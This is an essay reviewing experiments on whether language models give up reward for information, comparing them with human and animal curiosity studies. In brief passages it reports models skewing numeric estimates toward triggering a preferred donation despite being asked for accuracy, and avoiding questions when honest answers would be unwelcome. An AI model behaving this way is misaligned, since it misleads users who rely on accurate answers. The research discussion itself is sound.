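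These results support the view that the price and the wording themselves change what the model does. The reason is unclear, because the activity that the researchers copied could represent a sum, a cue that the expert is important, or a simple association between prices and buying. The researchers also mainly measured how strongly a model leaned towards asking, and a small change in that leaning often doesn't change its final choice.

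### Deference to experts

The word "expert" may have encouraged the models to ask. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers that supposedly came from friends, experts or other language models. Half the answers attributed to each source were wrong.

The models followed experts much more than the other sources. When nine experts all gave the same wrong answer, the models agreed with it 36.5% of the time on reading questions, 39.0% on reasoning questions and 63.9% on moral questions. When the same wrong answer supposedly came from nine language models, they agreed with it 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

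Deference to experts would explain why stated accuracy mattered so little in the expert task. If the word "expert" already suggests a reliable source, a model may give little weight to whether its stated accuracy is 60% or 95%. Deference could also explain why models asked the expert at high prices, if they had learned that consulting an expert is the responsible thing to do.

But Bajaj and Tiganj tested only following advice, not paying for it. Deference also doesn't explain why a zero-second wait would increase asking. Researchers could test the role of deference by keeping the price and accuracy the same and calling the expert a friend, a stranger or another model. If asking fell sharply, the "expert" label would be responsible for much of the asking.

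People sometimes pay for worthless expertise too. In *Would you Pay for Transparently Useless Advice?* (2015), Powdthavee and Riyanto found that people will pay for predictions of truly random outcomes after seeing only a short run of correct ones. Their participants had at least seen the predictor succeed, whereas the models were only told the expert's accuracy, which had little effect on their choices.

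### What training changed

You et al. trained three of the models to make better choices, using three methods. The first, which they call confidence-anchored payoff training, rewards the model for a higher expected score while discouraging changes to its answers. The second trains the model to copy the correct choice. The third trains it to lean strongly towards asking when the benefit is large and only slightly when it is small.

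The models' regret, calculated from the expected scores of the two actions, was 0.100 to 0.129 points per question before training. After training, it was 0.016 to 0.041, a reduction of 59% to 87%.

The full method reduced regret by 80%, but two control versions of Qwen3-4B still reduced it by 51% and 56%. In the first, the waiting charge never changed during training. In the second, the researchers mixed up the prices and accuracies in the prompts, so they no longer matched the choices the model was supposed to learn. A model can therefore avoid much of the loss without learning to use the stated terms, for example by asking less often overall.

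Training also made the models less consistent, although they lost fewer points. A 70% accurate expert who is free, an 80% accurate one who charges 0.1 and a 95% accurate one who charges 0.25 are all worth 0.7 points, so a model that only maximizes its score should make the same choice in all three cases. The models' choices differed within 5% to 10% of such groups before training and within 11% to 31% after it.

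Training a model to write out the calculation seems to work better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that used the accuracy stated in the prompt to find the chance of a mistake, multiplied that by the cost of a mistake, and compared the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, including tests on film preferences, a subject not covered in the training examples. When the prompt didn't state the accuracy, the model made up a figure and still followed the calculation, but its score fell to about 84%.

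Researchers can also penalize requests for help during training. *MASH* (2026) describes a method that rewards correct answers but reduces the reward each time the model searches for help. Models trained this way were better at searching when they didn't know the answer and not searching when they did. In the expert task, the seven models in the main experiment only read about the deduction for getting the expert's answer, and no later reward or penalty taught them to avoid it.

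### Letting a simple rule decide

Many models can now search the web or call other programs, so choosing when to ask for help matters outside experiments too. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) finds that models can overuse tools even when the tools are relevant to the task. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strong models often go over budget even when they are told after each call how much they have spent, partly because they keep retrying.

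You et al. tested whether a simple rule could choose better than the models. They gave eight small models 2,000 trivia questions and a tool for asking Qwen3-32B, which had answered 64% of similar questions correctly. In this experiment, the tool returned a real answer. The models lost 0.01 points per second of waiting, and waits lasted up to 150 seconds.

The rule compares the model's confidence with the expert's accuracy minus the charge, then picks the answer with the higher expected score. It earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. The model's and the expert's answers stayed the same, so the whole gain came from choosing better between them.

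An even simpler rule, based only on each model's average accuracy, worked just as well, so knowing which questions a model found difficult did not improve the score here. The simpler rule made the same choice for every question at a given charge. For a model that is right 45% of the time on average, it always asks at a charge of 0.1, when the expert is worth 0.54 points, and never asks at 0.2, when the expert is worth 0.44. The rule gained 0.185 to 0.276 points per question.

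The size of the gain depends on the point penalties in the experiment. In some conditions, asking or answering lost as much as 1.5 points, so a bad choice did far more damage than it would have under smaller penalties. Even so, the models failed to avoid some very obvious losses. Gemma requested help on 90.3% of the questions where doing so lost at least half a point, and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, did so on 72.0%.

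Phi-4-mini's behaviour also depended heavily on how the prompt described the delay. When the prompt presented the wait as information about a server, the model asked 68.6% of the time with no delay, 29.7% at 20 seconds and 70.8% at 150 seconds. No sensible trade-off between points and information would lead it to ask as often with a 150-second wait as with none.

Keeping the rule outside the model also avoids a loss of accuracy. Adding a table with the model's confidence and the expected score from asking to the science questions made the models' own answers less accurate, by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in the original version of the test. Unrelated text of the same length did much less harm, so numbers that help a model choose between two actions can interfere with answering the question.

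Wu and colleagues found a related benefit from having a model answer the question, estimate its confidence and weigh the rewards in separate requests, each using the result of the one before. On difficult science questions with a penalty of 8 points for a mistake, this raised GPT-4o's score from −3.21 to −0.05, where 1 is perfect. Putting all three steps in a single prompt didn't help consistently.

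### Why overpaying is poor evidence of curiosity

A model that gives up 1.5 points for an answer worth at most 1 meets Wang and Hayden's first condition for curiosity, which requires giving up reward. It also does this more often when it is unsure. Both findings could suggest that the model seeks the answer for its own sake, but several other results are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

A player who values information should give up more reward for a source that provides more of it. Suppose a model starts with four equally likely options, or 2 bits of uncertainty. If an expert's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, an answer from a 60% accurate expert provides about 0.4 bits, and one from a 95% accurate expert provides about 1.6. Yet four of the seven models asked the better expert less often, even though it provides four times as much information. The results therefore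 do not meet Wang and Hayden's third condition, that the sacrifice should vary with the information available.

A player who values an answer should also become less willing to buy it as the price rises. Participants in Bennett and colleagues' study bought early news of a lottery less often at each higher price, so their choices can indicate what the news was worth to them. Most of the seven models asked more often at the highest waiting charge than at none, so their choices can't be read the same way.

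In the multiple-choice task, the models never received the information they had given up reward for. Choosing 5 ended the trial, and the researchers calculated the score from the expert's stated accuracy. A model might have expected to see an answer, but the prompt offered the expert mainly as a way to answer the question. A model that chose the expert may therefore have been delegating, as someone might hand a tax return to an accountant without wanting to understand tax.

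A test for curiosity could work like the extra press suggested for the button game. The researchers would score the model's own answer first and then offer the expert's answer for a few points, so the model could no longer be delegating the question. A second option, for the same number of points, could show only a message that the trial was over. Models that chose both options equally often would be responding to the offer. If models preferred the expert's answer, and gave up more points for a more accurate expert, that would be much better evidence that they wanted to know.

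## Giving up coins for preferred content, and whether stated preferences move behaviour

In the expert task, models gave up points with little regard for what the answer was worth. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, instead asked models what they would like to talk about, then charged them coins to get to it. They were interested in AI welfare, and they argue that if a model's choices match its stated preferences, both measures are more likely to be tracking something real.

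### Four rooms of letters

The three models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all now well behind the company's current ones. To find each model's favourite subjects, Tagliabue and Dung gave it three open-ended prompts, 100 times each. When asked what they would most like to discuss, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 repeatedly chose consciousness and understanding. Sonnet 3.7 tended to choose AI and creativity, but its preference was less clear.

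Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each holding 20 letters written as messages from users. One room had letters on the model's favourite subjects, one had coding problems, one had repetitive tasks such as making lists, and one had criticism and belittling remarks. The model first toured the rooms and saw the opening 25 words of every letter. It could then move around, read letters or wait, and it automatically replied to each letter it read.

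Each model played ten sessions under each of three sets of rules. In the first, everything was free. In the second, the researchers announced after four letters that entering a room now cost 20 coins for the favourite subjects, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. They gave the model 200 coins to spend. In the third, entering a room instead earned 2 coins for the favourite subjects, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 20 for criticism.

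The table shows averages per session. Three of the figures for Opus 4 (4.4 letters, 154 coins and 110 coins) are calculated from the individual sessions, because the paper's printed averages are missing or don't match the session data.

| | Letters from favourite room | Share of all letters read | Letters from criticism room | Coins at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free entry | 4.6 | 42% | 2.0 | – |
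| Opus 4, entry costs coins | 6.0 | 36% | 4.4 | 154 |
| Opus 4, entry earns coins | 3.6 | 33% | 3.3 | 110 |
| Sonnet 4, free entry | 9.8 | 55% | 2.3 | – |
| Sonnet 4, entry costs coins | 3.8 | 28% | 3.6 | 130 |
| Sonnet 4, entry earns coins | 2.5 | 25% | 4.6 | 324 |
| Sonnet 3.7, free entry | 2.7 | 26% | 2.4 | – |
| Sonnet 3.7, entry costs coins | 3.3 | 27% | 2.8 | 173 |
| Sonnet 3.7, entry earns coins | 2.3 | 19% | 5.8 | 1,150 |

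With free entry, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the subjects they had named, while Sonnet 3.7 read about equally from all four rooms. Once entry cost coins, Sonnet 4 read fewer than half as many letters from its favourite room as before. It also often got stuck repeating the same action, so price may not explain the whole drop. Opus 4 read more letters from its favourite room, and their share of its reading fell only because its reading in the other rooms grew even more.

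These results compare free entry with a single set of prices. To see how choices shift as a price rises, researchers would have to vary the price of one room and keep the others fixed, much as Bennett and colleagues varied the price of their informative cards.

The models differed most when entering a room earned coins. Opus 4 still read slightly more letters from its favourite room than from the criticism room, which paid ten times as much, while both Sonnet models switched to the criticism room.

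### What the coins were worth

The instructions gave the models nothing to maximize. Tagliabue and Dung told them only "You are an AI agent reading letters", and acknowledge that they never explained what the coins were for or how many counted as a lot. It is therefore unclear whether a model that gives up 20 coins has given up any reward.

Neither the coins in the letter experiment nor the tokens in Kang and colleagues' trivia study were worth anything afterwards, but only the tokens were scarce. A single payment of 20 coins gave the model access to all 20 letters on its favourite subjects for as long as it stayed in the room. Entering every room once cost 42 coins, and Opus 4 spent about 46 on average. Only one of the 28 sessions with a recorded balance ended with no coins left.

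The share of letters is also a poor measure of what a model paid. In one session, Opus 4 finished with 198 of its 200 coins, so it never paid to enter its favourite room, but 4 of its 11 letters came from there. This is presumably because the first four letters were free and it could keep reading in whichever room it was in when charging began. The first room a model visited doesn't show what it would pay either, because the model chose it before hearing about coins.

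Tagliabue and Dung think the results show strong preferences, even though Sonnet 4's share dropped. They note that a 10% rise in price cuts purchases of most goods by about 10%, so a room that costs ten times as much as another should attract almost no visits. By that standard, a share of around 25% is high. But the comparison assumes that the buyer cares about money, and a model that ignored both the coins and the letters would also end up at about 25%. The price per letter also fell the longer the model stayed, so a model that paid 20 coins and read ten letters spent the same per letter as one that paid 2 coins and read a single critical letter.

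The sessions in which entering a room earned coins come closer to testing a real sacrifice, because each visit to the favourite room earned 18 fewer coins than a visit to the criticism room. But models could collect coins without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 spent most of its time going in and out of the criticism room, and in two sessions Sonnet 4 earned about 1,000 coins in similar ways. Their visits to that room are therefore weak evidence of how they felt about criticism.

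Tagliabue and Dung argue that the letters must have mattered, because otherwise all three models would have collected as many coins as possible. Opus 4 found the trick in several sessions but often wrote about a conflict between earning coins and reading what it valued, and once it refused to enter any more rooms. That is some evidence for their view. However, the models also differed in how well they understood the rules, and a model that misunderstands what reading costs can appear willing to give up coins for it. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 didn't grasp that it could keep reading after paying once.

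### A subject to write about

Even if the coins had been valuable, the models would mostly have been giving them up for a subject they preferred rather than for information. The letters were messages for the model to answer, so a letter about consciousness gave it a chance to write about consciousness but didn't answer a question it had asked. The tour had also shown the model how every letter began, which left little to find out about what each room contained.

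A model might still have wanted to read the rest of a letter, but the experiment can't distinguish that from liking the topic. The researchers did not measure how much new information each room offered, so we can't tell whether models paid more when there was more to learn. In some sessions, Sonnet 4 paid to enter its favourite room and then read nothing, which is hard to explain by either a desire for information or a liking for the topic.

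To test whether a model is drawn to the topic or to new information, researchers could keep the topic the same and vary what the model would learn. One room could hold letters on consciousness that the model had already read, and another could hold new ones. If the model gave up more coins for the new letters, the topic alone could not explain the difference.

### Ratings that predict choices

The letter experiment assumes that a model's reported preferences can help predict what it will do. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,305 tasks, from explaining computer code to counting to a billion. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each task. The models gave similar ratings when asked again, with an average correlation of 0.88.

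In separate conversations, the researchers showed each model 1,500 pairs of tasks and told it to choose one and do it. They stopped the model after it chose, before it started work. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other. The gap ranged from 8.2 points for GPT-4o mini to 15.9 for Gemini.

The link was much stronger in some models than in others. Nahum and colleagues fitted an equation that, leaving aside any constant term, has the form

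P(choose task A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

where d is the rating of task A minus the rating of task B, and β is how strongly the ratings predict choices. With a 12-point difference, the fitted values imply that GPT-4o mini would choose the higher-rated task about 82% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 56%.

A model could produce this pattern by favouring the task it can do in a pair, which is sensible whether or not it wants to do that task. The set included physical tasks that no chatbot can do and requests a model should refuse. Models often explained low ratings by saying that a task was unethical or beyond their abilities, and their ratings of motivation rose with their ratings of mastery.

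When the researchers promised $1,000 for completing one of the two tasks, models chose that task 81% of the time, compared with 50% without the promise. When they described one task as too difficult to be worth trying, models chose it only 12.5% of the time. The promise of money did not consistently improve the models' work, but discouraging messages reliably made it worse.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also finds strong and stable preferences in how models choose to spend their time, including a tendency to avoid questions when an honest answer would be unwelcome. Many of these preferences do not look deliberately trained. So there is good evidence that models choose consistently, but it is harder to establish whether their preferences motivate any behaviour beyond the choices themselves.

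### Preferred outcomes that did not improve the work

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether stated preferences move behaviour by offering models outcomes they had said they preferred. The researchers first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, or adopting different policies. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to make them, so the preferences were consistent.

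The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The researchers presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking for one entry and from the bottom third for the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome went with which.

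If a preferred outcome motivates a model, the entry for that outcome should win more than half the time. It won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and no model did reliably better than chance on any of the four tasks. The win rate did not clearly change when the model ranked the two outcomes further apart.

The quality of the work could change, however. When two entries had the same good cause attached, the one whose prompt ended with an appeal to use "the maximum care and effort" won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, such as research on biological weapons, the entry won 40.5% of the time against one written with no outcome attached.

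Zhou and Ackerman checked whether preferred outcomes failed to improve the models' entries because the models were already doing their best. They compared entries written for preferred outcomes with entries written under the ordinary prompt, which the appeal for effort had easily beaten. The entries for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time, so they were no better even though there was room for improvement.

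The wording of the prompt is a more serious concern. In a sample prompt from their post about the study, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the researchers describe the sponsor's plan to save 60 giant pandas and then tell the model to "focus solely on the essay topic". A model might ignore the pandas because it is following that instruction. Harmful outcomes did affect the work in the same competition format, so models were not ignoring the sponsor altogether. But developers train models to avoid helping with things like biological weapons, and this training could override the instruction where a mild preference would not.

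The appeal for effort worked, but this isn't a sign that the models want anything either, because the appeal is an instruction to write a better essay and models are trained to follow instructions.

### Why the two studies can both be right

A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* cited Nahum and colleagues' study as evidence that preferences do drive behaviour. In the comments on the post, the researchers replied that the two studies measure different things. Their own study tests preferences between outcomes, which other researchers have used to argue that models have human-like values. It keeps the task the same and changes only what the model's success would bring about. Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, and a model that reports high motivation for a task may only be predicting that it will do the task well.

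This reply is convincing about the quality of the work. Nahum and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between a model's motivation rating and its performance, but a model that expects to do badly at drawing a picture or counting to a billion would produce such a correlation without any motivation. The reply is less convincing about the choice results, because choosing a task is also behaviour.

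The findings agree more than the dispute suggests. In both studies, models chose consistently between options. Nahum and colleagues' promise of $1,000 changed which task models chose but had mixed effects on how well they did it. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that a desirable outcome doesn't improve an essay. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on their performance.

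### Reading a payment as a sign of wanting

A payment is a choice, so these studies suggest that it can show which option a model will tend to pick. They give much less reason to expect that the model would work harder to get that option. People who pay for something will usually also make an effort to get it, which is part of why psychologists can treat a payment as a sign of wanting. Someone who buys a concert ticket, for example, will probably also put up with a long journey to the concert. For models, researchers would have to show this extra effort separately. If Opus 4 pays 20 coins to enter a room about consciousness, we can't assume that it would write a better essay to earn those coins.

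Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume that models like these have no desires. Their result can't support this, because they tested only whether outcomes improve a piece of writing, and outcomes can affect models in other ways. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that would trigger the donation, even though the user had asked for accuracy. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

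A model's measured preferences can also depend on how researchers ask. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five kinds of prompt to measure models' preferences about the same 15 outcomes, including being shut down and doing repetitive work. The kind of prompt mattered for most of the differences between models, as 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on it and only 12.4% held across all five. The main analysis left out three of the eight models, including Claude, because they gave too few usable answers. Hung also designed a behavioural task with costs and rewards but did not run it, so the study doesn't show whether models' choices would match their stated preferences.

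## What these experiments can and cannot show about curiosity

The experiments on language models differ in whether the information was useful and in what a model had to give up to get it. The table compares the main experiments.

| Experiment | Was the information useful? | What did it cost? | Could the model decline it? | Human comparison | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing letters | Unclear, because the model may have been able to change its guess | Nothing, or an unstated part of a bonus | Yes | Figures from earlier studies | GPT-4o and eight others |
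| Two slot machines | Yes with six choices left, no with one | Points, if the less-known machine looked worse | Yes | Yes | GPT-3 and many later models |
| Biased button | Yes | Nothing | No | 46 people | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others |
| Information cards | There was no score | Nothing | In part | 198 students | Six, without thinking mode |
| Nexiom machine | Yes | Nothing | Yes | 306 adults | GPT-5 and five others |
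| Battleship | Yes | One of 15 questions | Yes | 42 people | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout |
| Little Alchemy 2 | Yes, for finding more elements | One of 500 tries | Only by repeating old pairs | 29,493 people | o1, DeepSeek-R1 and three others |
| Six potions | Only in a surprise test | Empty flasks | Yes, by repeating a known recipe | 175 people | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three others |
| Expert's answer | Yes at low prices, never at the highest | 0 to 1.7 points | Yes | No | Seven small open-weight models, then 46 |
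| Rooms of letters | There was no task | 2 to 20 coins, or lower earnings | Yes | No | Three Claude models |

Only the expert task and the rooms of letters set exactly how much reward a player must give up for information. Neither included people, so we don't know whether people would give up more than the information is worth under the same rules. In the slot machine task, players also lose points to get information, and there is a good human comparison, but the information usually helps them win.

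### Points that are worth nothing outside the game

Bennett and colleagues' participants took their lottery winnings home, but a language model can't spend its points when the game ends. A model that gives up 1.5 points for an expert's answer may therefore not be giving up a real reward. This weakens the conclusion that models sacrificed a reward in the expert task and the rooms of letters.

The best reply to the objection that models can't exchange points for anything is that points only need to guide a model's choices reliably. When You and colleagues showed models the expected score of each action, the models usually picked the higher-scoring action. Points worked as a goal in that setting, so giving them up for information under equally clear conditions would be a meaningful choice. Researchers can run this check first and exclude any model that fails it.

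Making the points matter more is harder. Developers could use the game's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that each time the model gave up points for useless information, it became less likely to do so again. But with enough training the model would probably stop, and the training would have removed the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure. A more practical option is to have the model give up something it needs later in the same task, such as attempts at a puzzle.

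### When paying means disobeying

The slot-machine prompts include an instruction to maximize winnings, so a model that knowingly gives up winnings for useless information is disobeying. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and a model that never makes this trade may simply be obedient. This weakens any claim that such a model lacks curiosity. It doesn't excuse poor exploration in long slot-machine games, where trying the less-known machine is a good way to increase winnings.

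People in the horizon task also play to maximize their total reward, as Luo and colleagues describe, so one could argue that the comparison is fair. But a person can ignore that goal for a moment and lose a few cents, while a chatbot's training may make it much less likely to do so.

Removing the instruction creates a different problem. When Tagliabue and Dung gave their models no goal, it was unclear whether the coins mattered at all. A better solution is to run the same game with several instructions, from "maximize your points" to "use your points as you like", and to offer a meaningless item for the same number of points as the information. If the model buys more information under the freer instruction but not more of the meaningless item, it was probably buying less before because it was following the stricter instruction. If purchases of both increase equally, the model probably interpreted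 the freer instruction as an invitation to spend.

### Tasks the model may have read about

A model may have learned the solution to a task, or the usual human results, from its training data. Psychologists have used the blicket detector since 2000 and the horizon task since 2014, and fans have posted the recipes for Little Alchemy 2 online. This possibility weakens findings in which models do well or resemble people, such as o1's 177 elements in Little Alchemy 2 or the human-like exploration of thinking models in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. A model might even give up reward for a trivia answer because its training data describes curious people doing so.

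Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, warn against a related mistake, treating what a model already knew as something it learned during the task. They suggest giving observations to one copy of an agent and withholding them from another. If the first copy then improves more at predicting new cases, the observations caused the extra improvement.

But familiarity can't easily explain failures. Minitaur's training included human choices in the horizon task, yet it missed most of the effect of having more choices left. Researchers can also make a task less familiar by changing its details, as they did with the made-up word "nexiom" and the shuffled potion recipes.

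Changing the names in a curiosity experiment may not be enough to disguise it, because a model could still recognize the offer of an answer it can't use. Detailed predictions are therefore better to test, such as how often the model gives up reward for an answer depending on the amount of reward and how much it has left to learn. These patterns would be harder for a model to imitate than the general idea that curious people give up reward for answers.

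### Answers that disappear with the conversation

Students in Kang and colleagues' study still remembered trivia answers 11 to 16 days later. A model without saved notes keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends, unless developers later train on it. An answer is therefore worth less to the model than to a person, who might use it later or tell a friend. This weakens the argument that a model is less curious than a person because it gives up less reward for answers.

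But people also pay for information that has no lasting use. Bennett and colleagues' participants paid to learn a lottery result a few seconds before they would have seen it anyway. A model's lack of memory can even make its choice to give up reward for information easier to interpret, because the model can't use the information in later conversations.

Researchers could test the effect of memory by letting some agents save notes, as the agents on the simulated island did, and telling others that their notes will disappear. If agents give up more reward for an answer when they can keep it, they are probably treating it as something that might be useful later.

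### Pigeons, goldfish and advance news

Animals can't explain their choices, so researchers who study animal curiosity also have to infer a motive from behaviour. In a common experiment, an animal chooses between two options, each of which leads to food or nothing after a short delay, such as 10 seconds. One option immediately produces a signal that shows which outcome is coming, while the other produces an uninformative signal. The animal can't use this information to get more food, and the informative option often provides less.

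*To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews these experiments in animals. Monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings have all preferred the informative option. Pigeons and starlings prefer it even when it is five times less profitable, like a 10% chance of food instead of a 50% chance. Rats don't keep choosing it when they lose a lot of reward by doing so. Goldfish show no preference, even though they learn how the options work.

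Researchers disagree about why animals give up four fifths of the available food for news they cannot use, a choice that looks like intense curiosity. Information may be rewarding in itself. In people and monkeys, brain cells that represent the value of food and water also respond to the value of information, and both species want advance news more when the outcome is less certain.

The animals may instead come to like the signal for food itself, much as a dog gets excited at the sound of its lead, because they often see the signal just before they eat. They could then choose the informative option without wanting to reduce their uncertainty.

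Bad news can help separate these explanations, because an animal that wants to know what will happen should want to learn about bad outcomes too. Pigeons don't seem to seek signals that clearly announce only bad outcomes. But rats have preferred the informative option even when no obvious signal announced that food was coming.

The preference could also be a foraging habit that doesn't suit the laboratory. In the wild, an animal that learns no food is coming can leave and look elsewhere, so advance news is useful. In the experiment it has to wait for the next trial, but it may still behave as if the news could help. The original version of this theory predicts a strong preference even when the animal has to give up a lot of food for the news, which fits pigeons and starlings but not rats.

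Animals might also use the signal to get ready, for example by moving towards the food. This is less plausible when they give up a lot of food, because the benefit of being ready is probably small.

The goldfish result is useful because goldfish also learn by association. If liking the food signal were enough to explain a preference for information, they should have preferred the informative option too. The researchers take this as support for the idea that some other species have evolved a special mechanism for reducing uncertainty. But this is one result from one species of fish, and nobody has tested an invertebrate.

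Language models could have similar habits. Looking something up often helps with real tasks, so training may teach a model to ask for answers even in a game where they are useless. Raters may also have rewarded models for checking their work. Either could help explain why models kept paying the expert when doing so guaranteed a loss.

A habit of this kind wouldn't rule out curiosity. People may be curious partly because knowledge has so often been useful. Ajuwon and colleagues point out that curiosity leads people to learn things when they can't calculate what the information will be worth. They would expect a curious animal to seek many kinds of information, including facts unrelated to food. If a model chose to see bad news as well as good, and gave up more reward when there was more to learn, its behavior would be harder to dismiss as a simple habit.

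Ajuwon and colleagues also suggest learning from research on animal memory. In 1998, Clayton and Dickinson found that scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when. The researchers called this "episodic-like" memory because they had tested what the birds could remember, not whether the birds consciously relived the past. Ajuwon and colleagues want similar behavioural criteria for "curiosity-like" behaviour. The term would suit language models too, because experiments like these can't show whether a model feels anything.

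### Two stricter accounts of curiosity

Ady and colleagues list five properties of specific curiosity, based on research on people and other animals. A curious learner tries to find a particular piece of missing information and stops once it has found it. It also looks for situations that will make it curious, as people do when they buy mystery novels. It can lose its curiosity about a question if it is distracted. The last property is coherent long-term learning, which includes developing preferences for certain subjects and kinds of puzzle.

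Researchers could easily test whether a model stops seeking an answer once it has it. After a model gives up reward for an answer, they could offer it the same answer again for the same amount of reward. A curious model should decline, because it has nothing left to find out. A model that tends to accept offers would probably accept this one too.

Researchers could also make the answer harder to reach. Ady and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put a trivia question beside a lift, with a note that the answer was in the stairwell. More people then used the stairs. A similar test for models could require several steps to find the answer, so that saying yes to a single offer would not be enough.

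Amayuelas and colleagues set different requirements and argue that current language-model agents explore by chance rather than out of curiosity. Their main reason is that a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay fixed while it works. New observations change only its prompt, and a higher temperature only makes its output more varied.

In their view, a curious agent must meet four requirements:

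1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. It improves those predictions using what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because they are likely to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations are no longer in its prompt.

Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose what to investigate. Few of the experiments on models come close to testing this. In the potion game, models could choose which recipe to learn, but the researchers had already chosen potions as the subject.

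Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent studying a new material. An agent that explores at random suggests many hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment it expects to learn the most from, and uses the result to revise its hypotheses and choose the next experiment.

Language models learn from what they read in a conversation, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet the first two requirements. But it doesn't by itself make a model choose informative actions, and what the model learned is lost when the text is gone. They cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), in which agents often came across a solution to their task and then failed to use it.

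It is possible to meet the four requirements. Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of WorldLLM, a system that writes down hypotheses about its environment, revises them as it observes more, and uses its prediction errors to decide what to do next. It does this without changing the language model's weights.

### Do they ask too much?

These requirements make sense for an agent meant to do research, but they are too strict as a general test of curiosity. A person with severe amnesia can want to know how a film ends, even if they will forget by the next day. That person would fail the fourth requirement, but we would still call them curious.

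Bennett and colleagues' participants paid to learn a lottery's result a few seconds early. Knowing that result doesn't help anyone predict the next lottery, so their purchases wouldn't count as curiosity under Amayuelas and colleagues' definition, although psychologists widely use such experiments to study curiosity.

Ady and colleagues' properties are easier to apply because they don't depend on a particular design. But they found very little research, even in people, on whether curiosity stops once someone has the answer. In the main exception, a study that used blurred pictures, people who had not seen the clear version reported more curiosity than those who had. Ady and colleagues also built a simple program in which three of the properties were enough to produce behaviour like a reader returning to a favourite bookshop. A model that lacks one property may therefore still behave in a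 recognizably curious way.

Neither account requires a learner to give up reward. To test the third requirement, Amayuelas and colleagues would let an agent choose between actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. Wang and Hayden's conditions require a sacrifice but don't require the learner to remember anything. A model could run excellent experiments when it loses no reward by doing so, yet never give up a point for an answer, while another could give up points for answers and then forget them all. Wang and Hayden's conditions are better for finding out whether a model gives up reward for information, and Amayuelas and colleagues' requirements are better for judging whether an agent can investigate something on its own.

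Amayuelas and colleagues also say that when a system's inner workings are hard to inspect, its curiosity "has not been demonstrated" until researchers test it, which is different from saying that the system isn't curious.

### A price for an answer that cannot help

A search in December 2026 found no study in which a language model gives up reward for information that can't affect its score. The slot-machine game with one free choice comes close, because the player has no later choice to use what it learns in. But the same machine provides both the information and the payout, so a player may choose the less-known machine in the hope of more points. The expert task also comes close, but the expert's answer replaced the model's own, and the model never saw it.

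A direct test would be simple to run. Suppose a model starts each game with 100 points and answers one multiple-choice question worth 20. A program locks in the answer and records the score without showing it. The model can then give up 0, 1, 5 or 20 points to see the correct answer. The prompt makes clear that seeing the answer can't change the score for the question and that the game will end afterwards.

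In other games, the model can give up the same numbers of points to see a random row of letters, described in the prompt as meaningless, instead of the answer. A habit of accepting offers should affect how often the model accepts each kind of offer equally. A model that only maximizes points might accept either offer when it requires no points, but never otherwise. A model that always accepted would give up an average of (0 + 1 + 5 + 20) / 4 = 6.5 points per game.

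The researchers also need to check that the model understands how many points it would give up. They could ask it, in a separate copy of the conversation so the questions don't influence its choice, how many of its original 100 points would remain if it accepted and whether the answer could change its score. If accepting takes 5 points, the correct replies are 95 and no. For reading numbers, You and colleagues counted a model as passing only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy was at least 95%, and the same standard would work here.

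But the models in the expert task could read prices and still made poor choices, so the test should also include useful information, such as the 80% accurate signal in the two-box game. If a correct guess earns 20 points, the signal is worth 6 points, so a model that makes this trade-off correctly should buy it for 0, 1 or 5 points but not for 20.

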